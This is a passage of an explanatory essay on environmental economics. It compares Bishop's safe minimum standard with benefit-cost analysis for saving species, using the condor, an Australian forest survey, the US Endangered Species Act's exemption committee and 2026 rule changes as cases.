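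Drug research is only a small part of what a mass extinction would affect. According to Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting*, new products may not even be the most important reason to preserve variety in nature. Simpson has also cautioned that economic theory does not guarantee that each addition to diversity matters less than the one before. The drug estimates are fairly good evidence against one popular argument for saving every species, but not against the others.

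### A dollar a century from now

All these figures depend on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future benefits and costs. A dollar of loss a century from now counts as 37 cents today at a rate of 1 percent, about five cents at 3 percent, and less than a hundredth of a cent at 10 percent. Costello and Ward used rates from 1 to 10 percent, a range that excludes only the lowest and highest 5 percent of answers in Martin Weitzman's survey of 2,160 economists. In Simpson and Craft's model, lowering the rate from 3 percent to 1 percent would triple the value of a species to $100,000.

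The usual defense of discounting is that investments grow. At 3 percent, $5.2 million set aside today would become $100 million in a century, enough to compensate later people for a loss of that size. Spending much more than $5.2 million to prevent the loss would then leave them poorer than they could have been. This defense works only if someone sets the money aside and money can make up for the loss. Bishop and Scott ask how it can be fair to count a dollar's worth of medicine as five cents because the patient will live a hundred years from now.

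Benefit-cost analysts can answer part of this objection without giving up discounting. If species become more valuable as technology advances, as Krutilla and Fisher's argument suggests, the analyst should raise their value each year before discounting it. With a yearly rise of 2 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit worth a dollar if enjoyed today would still count as 38 cents if enjoyed a century from now. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) reaches the related result that, under certain conditions, uncertainty about what later people will want has the same effect as a lower discount rate.

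### What divides the two camps

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities and payoffs. Supporters of benefit-cost analysis think that a rough estimate is better than none, and that research will improve it. Bishop thought that nobody knew even roughly what could happen more than a decade or two ahead, how likely each outcome was, or what it would be worth.

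There is some middle ground. In the dam example, officials who know only what the dam pays can work out what they would have to believe about the fish. Waiting is best if

p × (V − 4) > 4

where p is the chance that the fish proves valuable and V is its value in that case, in millions of dollars. A 5 percent chance of a value above $84 million would be enough, as would a 1 percent chance of a value above $404 million. Officials need not choose exact figures, but they still have to judge whether such a combination is believable. Bishop's approach asks them to make a similar judgment about whether the cost of preservation is worth bearing.

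The other disagreement is about whether fairness between generations belongs in the analysis. Economists who leave fairness to politics still build judgments about it into their method. An analyst who asks what people would pay to save a species assumes that they have no right to it, and one who discounts a loss at 3 percent decides how much it matters that the loss falls on later people. The safe minimum standard makes these choices easier to see, but that does not prove its own answer to them is right.

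### Nearly the same advice

In practice the two camps often agree. Krutilla and Fisher recommended that analysts first check whether a development is profitable, since many projects fail this test even before anyone counts the environmental damage. If it is profitable, analysts should compare its benefits with the preservation benefits they can measure. If the development's benefits are still greater, preservation should get the "benefit of the doubt". In the Krutilla group's study of Hells Canyon, a river gorge in the northwestern United States, the measurable preservation benefits were large enough to decide the question at the second step.

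In practice, this is almost the same as Bishop's rule of preserving a species unless the measurable cost is unacceptably large. Because the cost of saving the California condor was small, he did not estimate the benefits.

The two tests still differ in what "unacceptably large" means. Krutilla and Fisher consider a cost too large when it probably exceeds the full benefits of preservation, including those nobody can measure, while Bishop considers it too large when the public is unwilling to bear it. Suppose saving a fish species would cost a country $10 million, and analysts are confident that its full value is no more than $6 million. The country would let the species go extinct under Krutilla and Fisher's test, but might save it under Bishop's because it can easily afford $10 million. If saving a fishery would cost a poor country $5 billion and the fishery's full value was probably $6 billion,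 the country would save it under Krutilla and Fisher's test, but might find the cost intolerable under Bishop's.

The economist John Rolfe tried to bring the methods closer still. Bishop and Scott quote his 1995 suggestion that the standard's main role may be "to flag the preservation issues that are worthy of more detailed attention", rather than to provide a new way of making decisions. This fits the logic of quasi-option value, since officials who delay a dam while scientists study the fish keep the choice open until they know more. Most economists can easily accept the standard in this role, but it helps only when more study can reduce the uncertainty. If the scientists finish and still cannot say what the fish might be worth, officials have to fall back on one of the two tests.

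## How high is intolerably high?

Officials who apply Bishop's test to a fish of unknown value must decide whether saving it costs too much. Bishop added the cost limit because a strict minimax-loss rule would require a society to pay $299,999,999 to avoid a possible $300 million loss, however unlikely. He did not say where to set the limit, and economists have since disagreed about how to measure the cost and how much of it a society should bear.

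### A ceiling on the worst case

Bishop's amended rule is a form of bounded maximin, which means guarding against the worst case, but only up to a stated cost. Suppose preservation costs X and would prevent a loss that could be as large as L. A society with a ceiling of C preserves the species if

X < L and X ≤ C

Strict minimax loss has only the first condition. If L is $300 million and C is $3 million, it allows any cost below $300 million, while bounded maximin allows costs only up to $3 million.

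The first condition matters only if the worst loss might be smaller than the ceiling. If the ceiling is $3 million, officials who believe that an extinction could cost well over that will pay up to $3 million whether the true figure is $30 million or $30 billion. They can therefore apply the rule without a figure for the worst loss, but only because the ceiling largely determines their decision.

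Someone who weighs probabilities can end up with the same policy. A person who thinks the loss has probability p, and who is neutral about risk, will pay up to p × L to prevent it. This equals the ceiling when

p = C/L

If the chance of a $300 million loss is 1 percent, this person will pay up to $3 million, as the bounded rule requires. If the chance is higher, the person would be willing to pay more. Someone who dislikes risk might pay $3 million even if the chance were lower, as homeowners do when they buy insurance that costs more than their average loss.

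Whoever set the ceiling need not have had 1 percent in mind. Bishop's limit depends on how much living people are willing to give up for later generations, and they can decide that without naming a probability. But the calculation shows a problem with a fixed ceiling. A society that will pay at most $3 million to prevent either a $300 million loss or a $3 billion loss is acting as if the larger loss were a tenth as likely. It would also spend no more to save the soil organisms its crops depend on than to save an obscure clam. Most people would want a higher ceiling when more is at stake, but to set one they need some idea of the possible loss, which advocates of the standard say they lack.

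### Bishop's condor estimate

When Bishop published his paper in 1977, only about 50 California condors remained. People had shot many others, and farms and towns had replaced much of the land where condors fed on dead deer, elk and cattle. Their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have killed off the species. Bishop estimated that protecting the condor meant forgoing development worth about $3 million a year, most of it oil.

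He thought this figure was probably too high. He had assumed that oil would stay at about $10 a barrel. Leaving the oil in the ground only postponed its use, so if the price rose, the oil would be worth more later and waiting would cost less. He also hadn't subtracted the benefits of keeping the habitat wild, such as hiking and birdwatching.

Bishop compared the figure with what Americans spent on chewing gum. Saving the condor would cost perhaps 1 percent of that amount, and about the same share of what they spent on cat litter. The comparison is good evidence that the country could afford to save the bird, but it does not show that the bird was worth the money.

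At a discount rate of 3 percent, a cost of $3 million a year forever has a present value of $100 million. If the worst loss from extinction had a present value of $300 million, a risk-neutral person would pay this only if the chance of the loss were at least one in three. The chance would have to be higher if the rescue might fail. Bishop saw no sign that the condor was responding to protection, and thought it might already have crossed into its critical zone.

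The economist Paul O'Connell objected to an earlier version of the study that the costs of saving many species would add up. At the time, the federal government listed 188 American mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and the Smithsonian Institution estimated that about 2,000 American plants faced extinction. At $3 million a year each, saving the animals would have cost $564 million a year and saving the plants $6 billion. A society could therefore find the total cost intolerable even if it considered the cost of saving each species trivial.

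Bishop replied that the condor was unusual because it nested on land that might contain oil, and that most species would cost much less to protect. But he accepted that looking at one species at a time was a weakness, and he called for research on the cost of protecting whole ecosystems.

Later spending supports his view that a few species account for much of the cost. Brown and Flesher (2024), in *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species*, report that almost half of the money goes to two kinds of fish. The United States has listed more than 1,700 species since 1973, so the rest receive on average a little under $400,000 each a year. Adjusted for inflation, the $1.2 billion is less than Bishop's figure for what Americans spent on gum in 1977. However, these figures leave out forgone development, and a small budget may mean that a species is neglected rather than cheap to save.

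### What the condor has cost since

By 1982 only 22 condors were left, and in 1987 biologists captured the last wild one so that the species could breed safely. They began releasing captive-bred birds in 1992. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) lists 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 in the wild and 215 in captivity. A later count from the local news site BenitoLink gives 596, including 381 in the wild.

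Much of the cost has come from breeding, releasing and treating the birds, which Bishop's $3 million did not include. He could treat that figure as an upper limit only if the measurable benefits of preservation at least covered these direct costs. By 2007 the organizations involved were spending more than $5 million a year, about half of Bishop's figure adjusted for inflation. The Peregrine Fund's *Greater California Condor Recovery Effort* (2026) reports that the group alone has spent $30 million over 30 years and expects recovery to cost another $100 million over the next three decades.

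The main obstacle is lead poisoning. Condors swallow fragments of ammunition when they feed on animals that hunters have shot. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, lead has caused half of the 324 deaths of wild condors with a known cause since 1992. California has banned lead ammunition, but five of the nine condors that died of lead poisoning in 2025 were from its flocks.

The wild population does not yet sustain itself. In 2025, 22 wild condors died and only 16 chicks fledged in the wild, but the population grew because the program released 46 captive-bred birds. Deaths outnumbered wild fledglings in 2023 and 2024 too. The program has prevented extinction, but the wild population would probably shrink if the releases and treatment stopped.

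Bishop's comparison with fire insurance therefore fits the condor poorly. A homeowner knows next year's premium and what it buys, but the condor's rescuers took on a commitment of unknown length, and its cost depends partly on which ammunition hunters choose. If hunters switched to lead-free ammunition, the program would need to spend less on treatment, though some of the cost would move to the hunters.

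In the 1980s some scientists questioned whether to spend scarce conservation money on the condor, which they considered a hopeless cause, but no public body set a figure beyond which the country would give up. Today fundraising limits what can be spent. For 2026 The Peregrine Fund has a condor budget of $3.27 million and expects only $1.825 million in income. The Peregrine Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) adds that federal support for core field operations will fall significantly from 2026. A society can therefore stop protecting a species without deciding that the cost is intolerable.

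### Gross cost or net cost

The simplest measure of the cost is the full value of the forgone development. Many advocates of the standard have used this measure because it requires no estimate of what the species or its habitat is worth.

Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, objected that measuring the cost of preservation by forgone development alone may only serve to justify the largest projects, which may also be the most damaging. Suppose the highest tolerable cost is $10 million. A quarry worth $8 million would wipe out a rare plant and do no other harm. A dam worth $50 million would wipe out the same plant and destroy fishing and forests worth $45 million. If officials count only forgone development, they reject the quarry and approve the dam, although the dam leaves society with a smaller net gain. If they subtract the value of the fishing and forests, stopping the dam costs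 $5 million, and they reject both projects.

Crowards proposed measuring the cost as the benefits of development minus the expected benefits of preservation. Society would then preserve the species if

D − E ≤ C

where D is the value of the development, E is the expected value of what it would destroy, and C is again the ceiling. If C is zero, this is ordinary benefit-cost analysis. With a ceiling of $10 million, it is benefit-cost analysis with a $10 million margin in favor of preservation.

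Seidl and Tisdell think that Crowards and other later writers wrongly made the standard a supplement to benefit-cost analysis. Crowards's formula also requires an expected value for the species itself, which advocates of the standard think nobody can supply.

Bishop had already taken a middle course by subtracting only the benefits that economists can measure from the cost of preservation. In the example, subtracting these benefits stops the dam, because analysts can estimate the value of fishing and forests without knowing what the plant is worth. Crowards's objection is therefore a good reason to reject gross cost, but not a good reason to estimate the expected value of every species.

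### Intolerable to whom?

Even a perfect measure of net cost would not show what level is intolerable. Bishop left that judgment to the public, but people do not share the cost equally. Seidl and Tisdell take up the economist Ulrich Hampicke's question of for whom the cost is unacceptable. Hampicke thought that in many conservation disputes in developing countries, a fairer distribution of wealth would make the question unnecessary. In his view, the living are really being asked to share more fairly, even though later generations seem to be demanding a sacrifice from them.

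This argument is persuasive when protecting a habitat costs a country little but would ruin a few of its people, because the country can compensate them. It is less persuasive when the total cost is large, since compensation changes who pays without reducing that cost.

What counts as an intolerable cost depends greatly on who is asked, as a dispute over an Australian forest shows. Rogers and Sinden (1993), in *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*, studied 561 hectares of old-growth forest at Chaelundi in New South Wales. The forest was home to 18 rare or threatened species (3 plants and 15 animals). If it were left unlogged, sawmills would lose $900,000 in profit and four forest workers would lose their jobs.

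Rogers and Sinden asked residents of two towns which would be worse, losing the species or losing the income and jobs, then raised the economic loss step by step. They surveyed 50 people in Dorrigo, a timber town, and two groups of 80 in Armidale, about 200 kilometers away. They told the second Armidale group that the species also lived elsewhere and presented the choice as a statewide one, with much larger job losses at the higher steps. The table shows the share of each group that still considered losing the species worse.

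| Economic loss | Armidale, Chaelundi only | Armidale, species also elsewhere | Dorrigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 and four jobs | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| $2 million | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| $100 million | 74% | 36% | 42% |

A majority in every group was willing to bear the actual cost of saving the forest, so by Bishop's test the loggers should have left it standing. The groups differed much more about the highest cost they would accept. About half of the first Armidale group would have accepted any loss of income, however large, while 44 percent of the Dorrigo group chose income over the species at every step from $2 million upward. Just over half of the people surveyed in Dorrigo worked in the timber industry or were otherwise directly involved in it.

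The Dorrigo majority is uncertain because a sample of only 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the town could have been evenly divided. The Armidale answers are weak for a different reason. Nobody had to pay, so the half who set no limit showed strong approval of the goal but gave little evidence of what they would give up to achieve it. Rogers and Sinden themselves suggest that these people may have been asking for better forest management rather than offering to make themselves poorer.

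The answers were also inconsistent. People who heard that the species lived elsewhere were less willing to give up income for them, as one would expect. Yet 81 percent of that group said no species loss was acceptable, compared with 68 percent of the other Armidale group. Rogers and Sinden interpret this as caution under uncertainty, but people may also have answered the two questions without connecting them.

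The objection about adding up costs also applies to forests. Protecting Chaelundi threatened four forest jobs, but an environmental impact study estimated that ending all old-growth logging in the region would eliminate 600 of the region's 3,000 forestry jobs. If officials asked about one forest at a time, residents might agree to protect each one, even though they would have rejected the total job losses.

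### Comparing the cost with existing spending

Officials can also compare the cost with what a government already spends in the same field. Drucker (2006) did this for farm animal breeds in *An application of the use of safe minimum standards*, using data from three case studies in Mexico and Italy. The standard would have cost less than 1 percent of the subsidies that livestock farming already received. The benefits of conservation were more than 2.9 times the costs.

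Subsidies are a better comparison for conservation costs than spending on chewing gum, because a government that already supports livestock farming can hardly call an extra 1 percent intolerable and could move the money within its budget. But Drucker's cases did not test the cost limit, because conservation that returns 2.9 times its cost would pass an ordinary benefit-cost test. Drucker also concluded that researchers would have to measure the components of the cost much more fully before officials could use the method.

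The cost also depends on how a society protects a species. In their 1970 study of the California tule elk, which had fallen to between 250 and 300 animals, Ciriacy-Wantrup and William Phillips estimated the cost of expanding the herds on public land. They compared this cost with the benefits from tourism, hunting and scientific research, and found that the possible losses from failing to protect the elk were large by comparison. According to Rogers and Sinden, managers kept the herds at a sustainable size and stopped them from spreading onto farmland. Because a wasteful plan can make almost any species look too expensive to save, officials should compare the limit with the cost of the cheapest plan that would work.

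### Acting before the limit is reached

Rescuing a species usually becomes more expensive as its population shrinks, so the limit on cost also affects when a society has to act. Farmer and Randall treat intolerable cost as a trigger point for the standard, and note that societies willing to sacrifice less must act earlier.

In the earlier example, protecting a fish population cost $2 million when 300 were left and $40 million when 60 were left. Suppose it would cost $10 million when 150 were left. A country willing to pay up to $50 million can wait until the population falls to 60, though waiting is wasteful. A country willing to pay only $10 million has to act by the time the population falls to 150. If it waits until 60 are left, the rescue costs four times its limit, and it may give up under Bishop's rule.

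Farmer and Randall's argument implies that a country with a low cost limit should start conservation sooner. Without an early trigger for action, the limit rewards delay. A developer who opposes a $2 million program can stall until the rescue costs $40 million, then argue that the cost is intolerable. A government could remove the incentive to stall by basing the decision on what the rescue would have cost when the decline first became clear, but it would still have to find the $40 million.

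Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the standard to be cheap only if people acted before the situation became desperate, and Bishop repeated this condition. The condor's rescuers did not meet the condition, since they started captive breeding when only about two dozen birds were left.

To act early, officials have to forecast the cost of a later rescue. This is easier than forecasting the value of a species to people a century from now, because other programs provide evidence about the cost of land, patrols and captive breeding. The forecast can still miss important costs. Bishop's estimate for the condor was mainly about oil, but its rescuers now spend much of their effort on lead poisoning.

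### Is a rule without a stated limit empty?

Unless someone specifies how high a cost is intolerable, the safe minimum standard forbids nothing, because a government can let any species die out and claim that saving it would have cost too much.

This goes too far, because the rule still excludes some reasons for allowing an extinction. Officials may not give up a species merely because nobody has found a use for it, or because a dam's measured benefits exceed its measured costs by a dollar. They have to show that the sacrifice is too great, which they cannot plausibly do when the cost is small. New South Wales had about six million people, so the $900,000 from Chaelundi came to about 15 cents per person, and the state could have compensated the four workers.

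The objection is much stronger in expensive cases. A country could not use the chewing gum comparison or the Chaelundi survey to decide whether to give up a $1 billion project for a fish. Many legal rules are similarly vague. Drivers must take "reasonable care", for example, and courts have gradually worked out what that means by deciding cases. The cost limit could become clearer in the same way, but only if a public body decides the hard cases and explains its reasons, as the cabinet-level committee that can grant exemptions from the US Endangered Species Act is meant to do.

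A government could instead announce a cost limit in advance. A limit for each species would be easy to apply, but it would not cap the total cost, and it would give developers a reason to push their estimates just above the limit. A limit on total spending would cap the total by turning the standard into a budget. With $100 million a year, officials could save 200 species at $500,000 each or 33 at $3 million each. They would then have to abandon some species that nobody considers intolerably expensive to save.

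Officials can make the limit more consistent, without setting a fixed figure, by working out the probabilities their decisions imply. Suppose a government pays $5 million to save a bird whose loss could cost $100 million, then refuses to pay $1 million to save a plant whose loss could cost just as much. If the government is neutral about risk, it is acting as if the bird's extinction were more than five times as likely to cause a $100 million loss as the plant's. It should be able to give a reason for that difference, such as better evidence about the bird, or change one of the decisions.

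## The rule in United States endangered species law

The United States has had a working version of the safe minimum standard since 1973, when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Congress did not adopt the economists' rule by name, but the Act protects species in danger without first requiring an estimate of their worth. Sagoff, in *On the Preservation of Species*, points out that earlier federal laws had only encouraged agencies to consider endangered species. In 1978 Congress added a cost limit and a public body to apply it.

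### How the Act protects a species

The Fish and Wildlife Service runs the Act for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service runs it for most marine species. They list a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. They must base listing decisions on biological evidence alone, without considering the cost of protection. Congress set no minimum viable population or probability of extinction for listing, so the agencies judge each species separately.

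Under section 7 of the Act, every federal agency must make sure that any action it carries out, funds or authorizes is "not likely to jeopardize the continued existence" of a listed species. An agency that wants to build a dam, for example, asks one of the two wildlife agencies for a biological opinion. If the wildlife agency finds that the dam would likely jeopardize a species, it proposes changes to the project that would avoid this. Section 9 prohibits anyone, including private citizens, from "taking" endangered animals, which includes killing, capturing and harming them.

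Officials use benefit-cost analysis when they designate critical habitat, the areas a species needs for its recovery. They may leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result. The designation restricts only projects that need federal land, money or permission.

The Act does much more to prohibit harm than to require recovery. A federal agency may not wipe out a fish species, but Congress can decline to fund the species' recovery program, and a species already in decline may then go extinct without anyone breaking the law.

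### A law with no cost limit

Courts soon disagreed about whether agencies could weigh a species against a project. Sagoff describes a 1976 case in which a federal appeals court let the Army Corps of Engineers proceed with a project likely to jeopardize the Indiana bat, because the Corps had balanced the project's benefits against the environmental damage. A year later, another appeals court rejected any such balancing in a case about the Tellico Dam in Tennessee.

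The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, started building the dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the fish as endangered in 1975. By then the dam was well advanced, and no other population of the fish was known.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the dam. The majority held that Congress had meant to halt and reverse the trend toward extinction "whatever the cost". It said a court could not balance the value of endangered species against a definite sum, even $100 million, because Congress had treated that value as incalculable. Read this way, the Act was close to Ciriacy-Wantrup's base level "under all conditions".

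TVA had already spent most of the money for the dam and could not recover it whatever the Court decided, so stopping the project sacrificed less than it appeared to. The cost of saving the fish was the benefit of a finished dam, minus the cost of finishing it and the value of the free-flowing river and farmland it would flood. The justices did not need to calculate this cost because they thought the law made it irrelevant.

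### The Endangered Species Committee

Congress responded within months. It kept the ban on jeopardizing species but created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the ban. Journalists nicknamed the committee the God Squad because it can decide whether a species survives.

Federal officials cast six of the Committee's seven votes: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The interior secretary chairs the Committee. The president appoints someone from the affected state to cast the seventh vote. If a project affects several states, their representatives share that vote.

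A federal agency, a state governor or a company seeking a federal permit can apply for an exemption after biologists have found jeopardy. At least five members, voting in person, must agree that:

- there is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest
- it is of regional or national significance
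- neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act prohibits while biologists are still reviewing the project.

The Committee must also require reasonable measures to limit the damage, such as breeding programs or new habitat, at the applicant's expense.

The second condition makes the cost of preservation smaller than the value of the project. Suppose a dam would be worth $50 million, and a smaller dam elsewhere would be worth $45 million and spare the fish. Saving the fish then costs $5 million, because the country can still build the smaller dam. The last condition removes one incentive to delay, since a developer cannot pour concrete during the review and then argue that stopping would be wasteful.

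But "clearly outweigh" is a different test from Bishop's "unacceptably large". If the only alternative were worth $20 million, the $50 million dam would clearly outweigh it, although the country could easily afford to give up $30 million. The members can refuse such a dam as contrary to the public interest, but they do not have to. They must also decide how much the fish itself adds to the benefits of the alternative, the valuation problem that the safe minimum standard was supposed to avoid. Sagoff objects that Congress created a complicated procedure for appeals without stating any principle for deciding them.

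### Tellico, Grayrocks and the spotted owl

Agencies and companies have seldom used the procedure. Before 2026 they had started it six times, and only three cases reached a decision.

The Committee decided the first two on the same day in January 1979. It unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the dam was about 95 percent complete, yet its total benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Because Tellico failed an ordinary benefit-cost test, the Committee never had to decide how much the snail darter was worth or how high a cost would be intolerable.

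Congress overruled the Committee the same year with a clause in a spending bill that authorized the dam regardless of the Act. TVA closed the gates in November 1979 and flooded the valley. Biologists had moved some snail darters to another river, where the fish survived, and later found other populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the species as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022.

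In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues reported in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* that the snail darter had never been a separate species. After comparing its genes and anatomy with those of related fish, they classified it as an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, replied that the researchers were too ready to lump populations together.

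If Ghezelayagh and colleagues are right, the Tellico Dam could have destroyed a distinctive population but not a species. The threatened loss would then have been less serious than people believed, which would show that ignorance can also lead people to overestimate a loss. This would not make the Court's decision wrong, because the 1973 Act already covered interbreeding groups smaller than a species, and nobody in 1978 had the genetic evidence.

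The Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming threatened to reduce the flow in a stretch of the Platte River in Nebraska where endangered whooping cranes stop during migration. A federal court had halted the project partly for that reason. The developers then agreed to limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust to maintain the cranes' habitat, and the Committee granted an exemption on those terms. The threat of a ban had led to a cheaper way of protecting the cranes, so the Committee again avoided choosing between a species and a large sum of money.

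The third case came closer to a real conflict. The federal Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 tracts of Oregon forest where the northern spotted owl lived. In May 1992 the Committee voted five to two to exempt 13 of the sales and refused the other 31. Environmental groups sued, alleging that White House officials had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that such private contacts were illegal and ordered an inquiry into whether they had taken place. The Bureau, by then under President Clinton, withdrew its request.

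Later officials can learn little from these cases about what cost is intolerable. The Committee rejected a bad investment, approved a settlement, and gave each side part of what it wanted in a third decision that did not last.

### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

On 31 March 2026 the Committee met again and unanimously exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, for as long as that activity lasts. This was the Committee's third exemption, after Grayrocks and the owl timber sales, although some news reports called it the first. It was the first granted on national security grounds.

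A separate clause of the Act says that the Committee "shall grant" an exemption, notwithstanding any other provision, if the defense secretary finds it necessary for reasons of national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his finding on 13 March. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that the finding required it to grant the exemption, and that the usual application and tests did not apply.

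The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. About 50 remain, far fewer than any proposed minimum viable population. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that collisions with ships serving the oil industry were likely to jeopardize the whale's survival, and set out measures to avoid the collisions.

Neither the order nor Defense Secretary Hegseth's reasons compare the cost of protecting the whale with the benefits of drilling. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026), Hegseth's main concern was lawsuits. Environmental groups were challenging the biological opinions that allowed drilling to continue, and he argued that a court might strike down the opinions and halt production. He connected a production halt with high energy prices and military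 readiness. He cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit as evidence that legal uncertainty was already disrupting the industry.

Hegseth accepted that drilling did not face a halt at the time, but thought it necessary to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes". "Vacatur" means a court striking down an agency's decision. This applies worst-case reasoning to the oil supply instead of the whale. A comparison would have had to consider how likely a halt was and how long it would last. There was some evidence on both points, because when a federal judge in Maryland struck down an earlier opinion on Gulf drilling in 2024, she delayed the effect of her ruling so that the agency could write a new one.

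The order also requires existing wildlife protection measures, which the Committee calls "robust", to continue. If companies follow them, the exemption saves the industry little of the cost of protecting the whale and mainly removes the legal duty and the risk of losing in court. The Harvard program notes that it is unclear whether or how anyone could enforce the measures under the Act now that the duty behind them no longer applies. The Committee did not consider whether saving the whale cost too much.

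A country may reasonably put defense ahead of a species, but under the Committee's reading, the security clause lets one official make that choice without showing that protecting the species would cost too much.

Three lawsuits challenge the exemption. According to the Harvard program, the Center for Biological Diversity argues that the security finding has no rational basis and contradicts the evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council also calls the decision arbitrary. In the third suit, a group of organizations adds that the Committee had to follow its normal procedures and require measures to limit the damage, and that it could not exempt such a broad set of activities at once.

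The groups sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., although the Endangered Species Committee had maintained in its order that only the appeals courts covering the Gulf states could hear a challenge. On 24 June, the Maryland judge dismissed a challenge to the 2025 biological opinion because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The environmental groups said they would continue to fight the exemption in Washington.

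### Habitat and the meaning of "harm"

In July 2026 the administration also changed how the Act works in ordinary cases. The first change concerns the word "harm", which is part of the Act's definition of taking an animal. Since 1981 the Fish and Wildlife Service had defined harm to include serious habitat damage that actually killed or injured wildlife by disrupting its breeding, feeding or shelter. A landowner could therefore break the law by cutting down the trees where an endangered bird nested, even without touching a bird. The Supreme Court upheld this definition as reasonable in *Sweet Home* (1995).

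The two wildlife agencies withdrew the definition, effective 14 September 2026. They explain in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) that a reasonable reading is no longer enough, because the Supreme Court has since told judges to look for the single best meaning of a law. They adopt Justice Antonin Scalia's view, from his dissent in *Sweet Home*, that taking means acting directly against particular animals. They argue that Congress meant to protect habitat by restricting federal projects and buying private land, and that the old definition turned a ban on hunting and capture into a land-use regulation.

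This argument concerns what Congress wrote in 1973, not whether the old rule cost too much. Buying land would protect the same habitat and be fairer to the owner, but the government withdrew the definition, and the protection it provided, without increasing the budget for buying habitat.

The change matters because owners who clear most of a forest can push its birds into the critical zone even if nobody shoots them. Section 7 still protects habitat where a project needs federal money or permission, and existing permits remain valid.

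Opponents challenged the rule in court almost at once, filing three lawsuits by 17 July (National Law Review, 2026, *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act*). Several states sued on 9 September. The Justice Department was defending the rule in October (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*), and the courts had not finally settled the question by 17 October (Jones, 2026, *ESA Legal Challenges Test Species Protections*).

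### A larger role for economics

Two other rules, which took effect on 20 August 2026, make costs a factor in some Fish and Wildlife Service decisions. *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that both resemble rules that the first Trump administration issued and the Biden administration withdrew. Neither rule allows officials to consider costs when deciding whether to list a species.

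Until August, a species that the Service listed as threatened automatically received most of the protections for endangered species, unless the Service wrote special rules for it. Newly listed threatened species now receive only the protections that the Service writes for each one, after considering the economic effects. The Service intends to issue these protections when it lists a species, but has no deadline for doing so.

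Tailored rules can exempt activities that do little harm, and the marine agency has always used them. But if cost considerations weaken protection for threatened species, more of them may become endangered before they get full protection, and rescuing them then costs more.

The other rule covers critical habitat. The Service must now study whether to exclude an area when a company or another party presents credible information about a meaningful economic impact. If the benefits of excluding the area outweigh those of including it, the Service must exclude it. Previously, the Act only allowed it to do so. The rule's text, in CustomsMobile's *Impact analysis and exclusions from critical habitat* (2026), makes one exception, when leaving the area out "will result in the extinction of the species".

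That exception sets a dangerously low minimum. Suppose a fish lives in five stretches of river and needs three to survive. If excluding each stretch is worth more to the economy than protecting it, the Service must exclude the first and then the second, and can refuse only at the third. That leaves the fish no margin for a drought or a mistake about how much habitat it needs. Officials who want to protect an area must also show that excluding it will result in extinction. They could hardly show that if exclusion would raise the chance of extinction from 10 to 40 percent. Under the safe minimum standard, they would keep the area unless the cost was intolerable.

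Officials must also accept economic impact figures from states, tribes and companies with permits on federal land, unless officials have evidence to rebut those figures. These parties often know the costs best, but a company that wants an exclusion has a reason to overstate them, and nobody has comparable first-hand knowledge of what the species is worth. Conservation groups made a similar complaint when they sued over the rule in July. *Lawsuit seeks to block Trump habitat rule that favors economic interests* (Cheuk, 2026) quotes their claim that the rule gives industry "an effective veto". The states' September lawsuits also covered the rules on habitat and threatened species, and Jones lists challenges to those rules as still active in mid-October.

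### The cost of protecting river fish

How often an economic test leads officials to exclude habitat depends on how they measure the cost. In *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998) treated excluding areas from critical habitat as a practical form of the cost limit and examined it in two river basins in the American West. In the Colorado River basin, the Fish and Wildlife Service designated 1,980 miles of river as critical habitat in 1994 for four endangered fish, including the razorback sucker and the humpback chub. The second case covered the woundfin and other native fish of the Virgin River, which flows through Utah, Arizona and Nevada.

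The fish need water that farms, cities and power companies also want. The economists modelled whole regional economies to estimate the cost of leaving that water in the river. An input-output model traces a loss through the chain of suppliers, assuming that every business keeps buying the same things in the same proportions. A general equilibrium model also allows prices to change and workers and money to move to other uses.

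In an invented example, farmers lose the water to grow $10 million worth of hay, and their suppliers and truckers lose $6 million in sales. An input-output model gives a loss of $16 million. A general equilibrium model might put the loss at $5 million, because it allows for some workers finding other jobs and some land going to crops that need less water. The whole region matters too, because water that farmers leave in a river can generate electricity or supply a city downstream, and gains in one state may partly offset losses in another.

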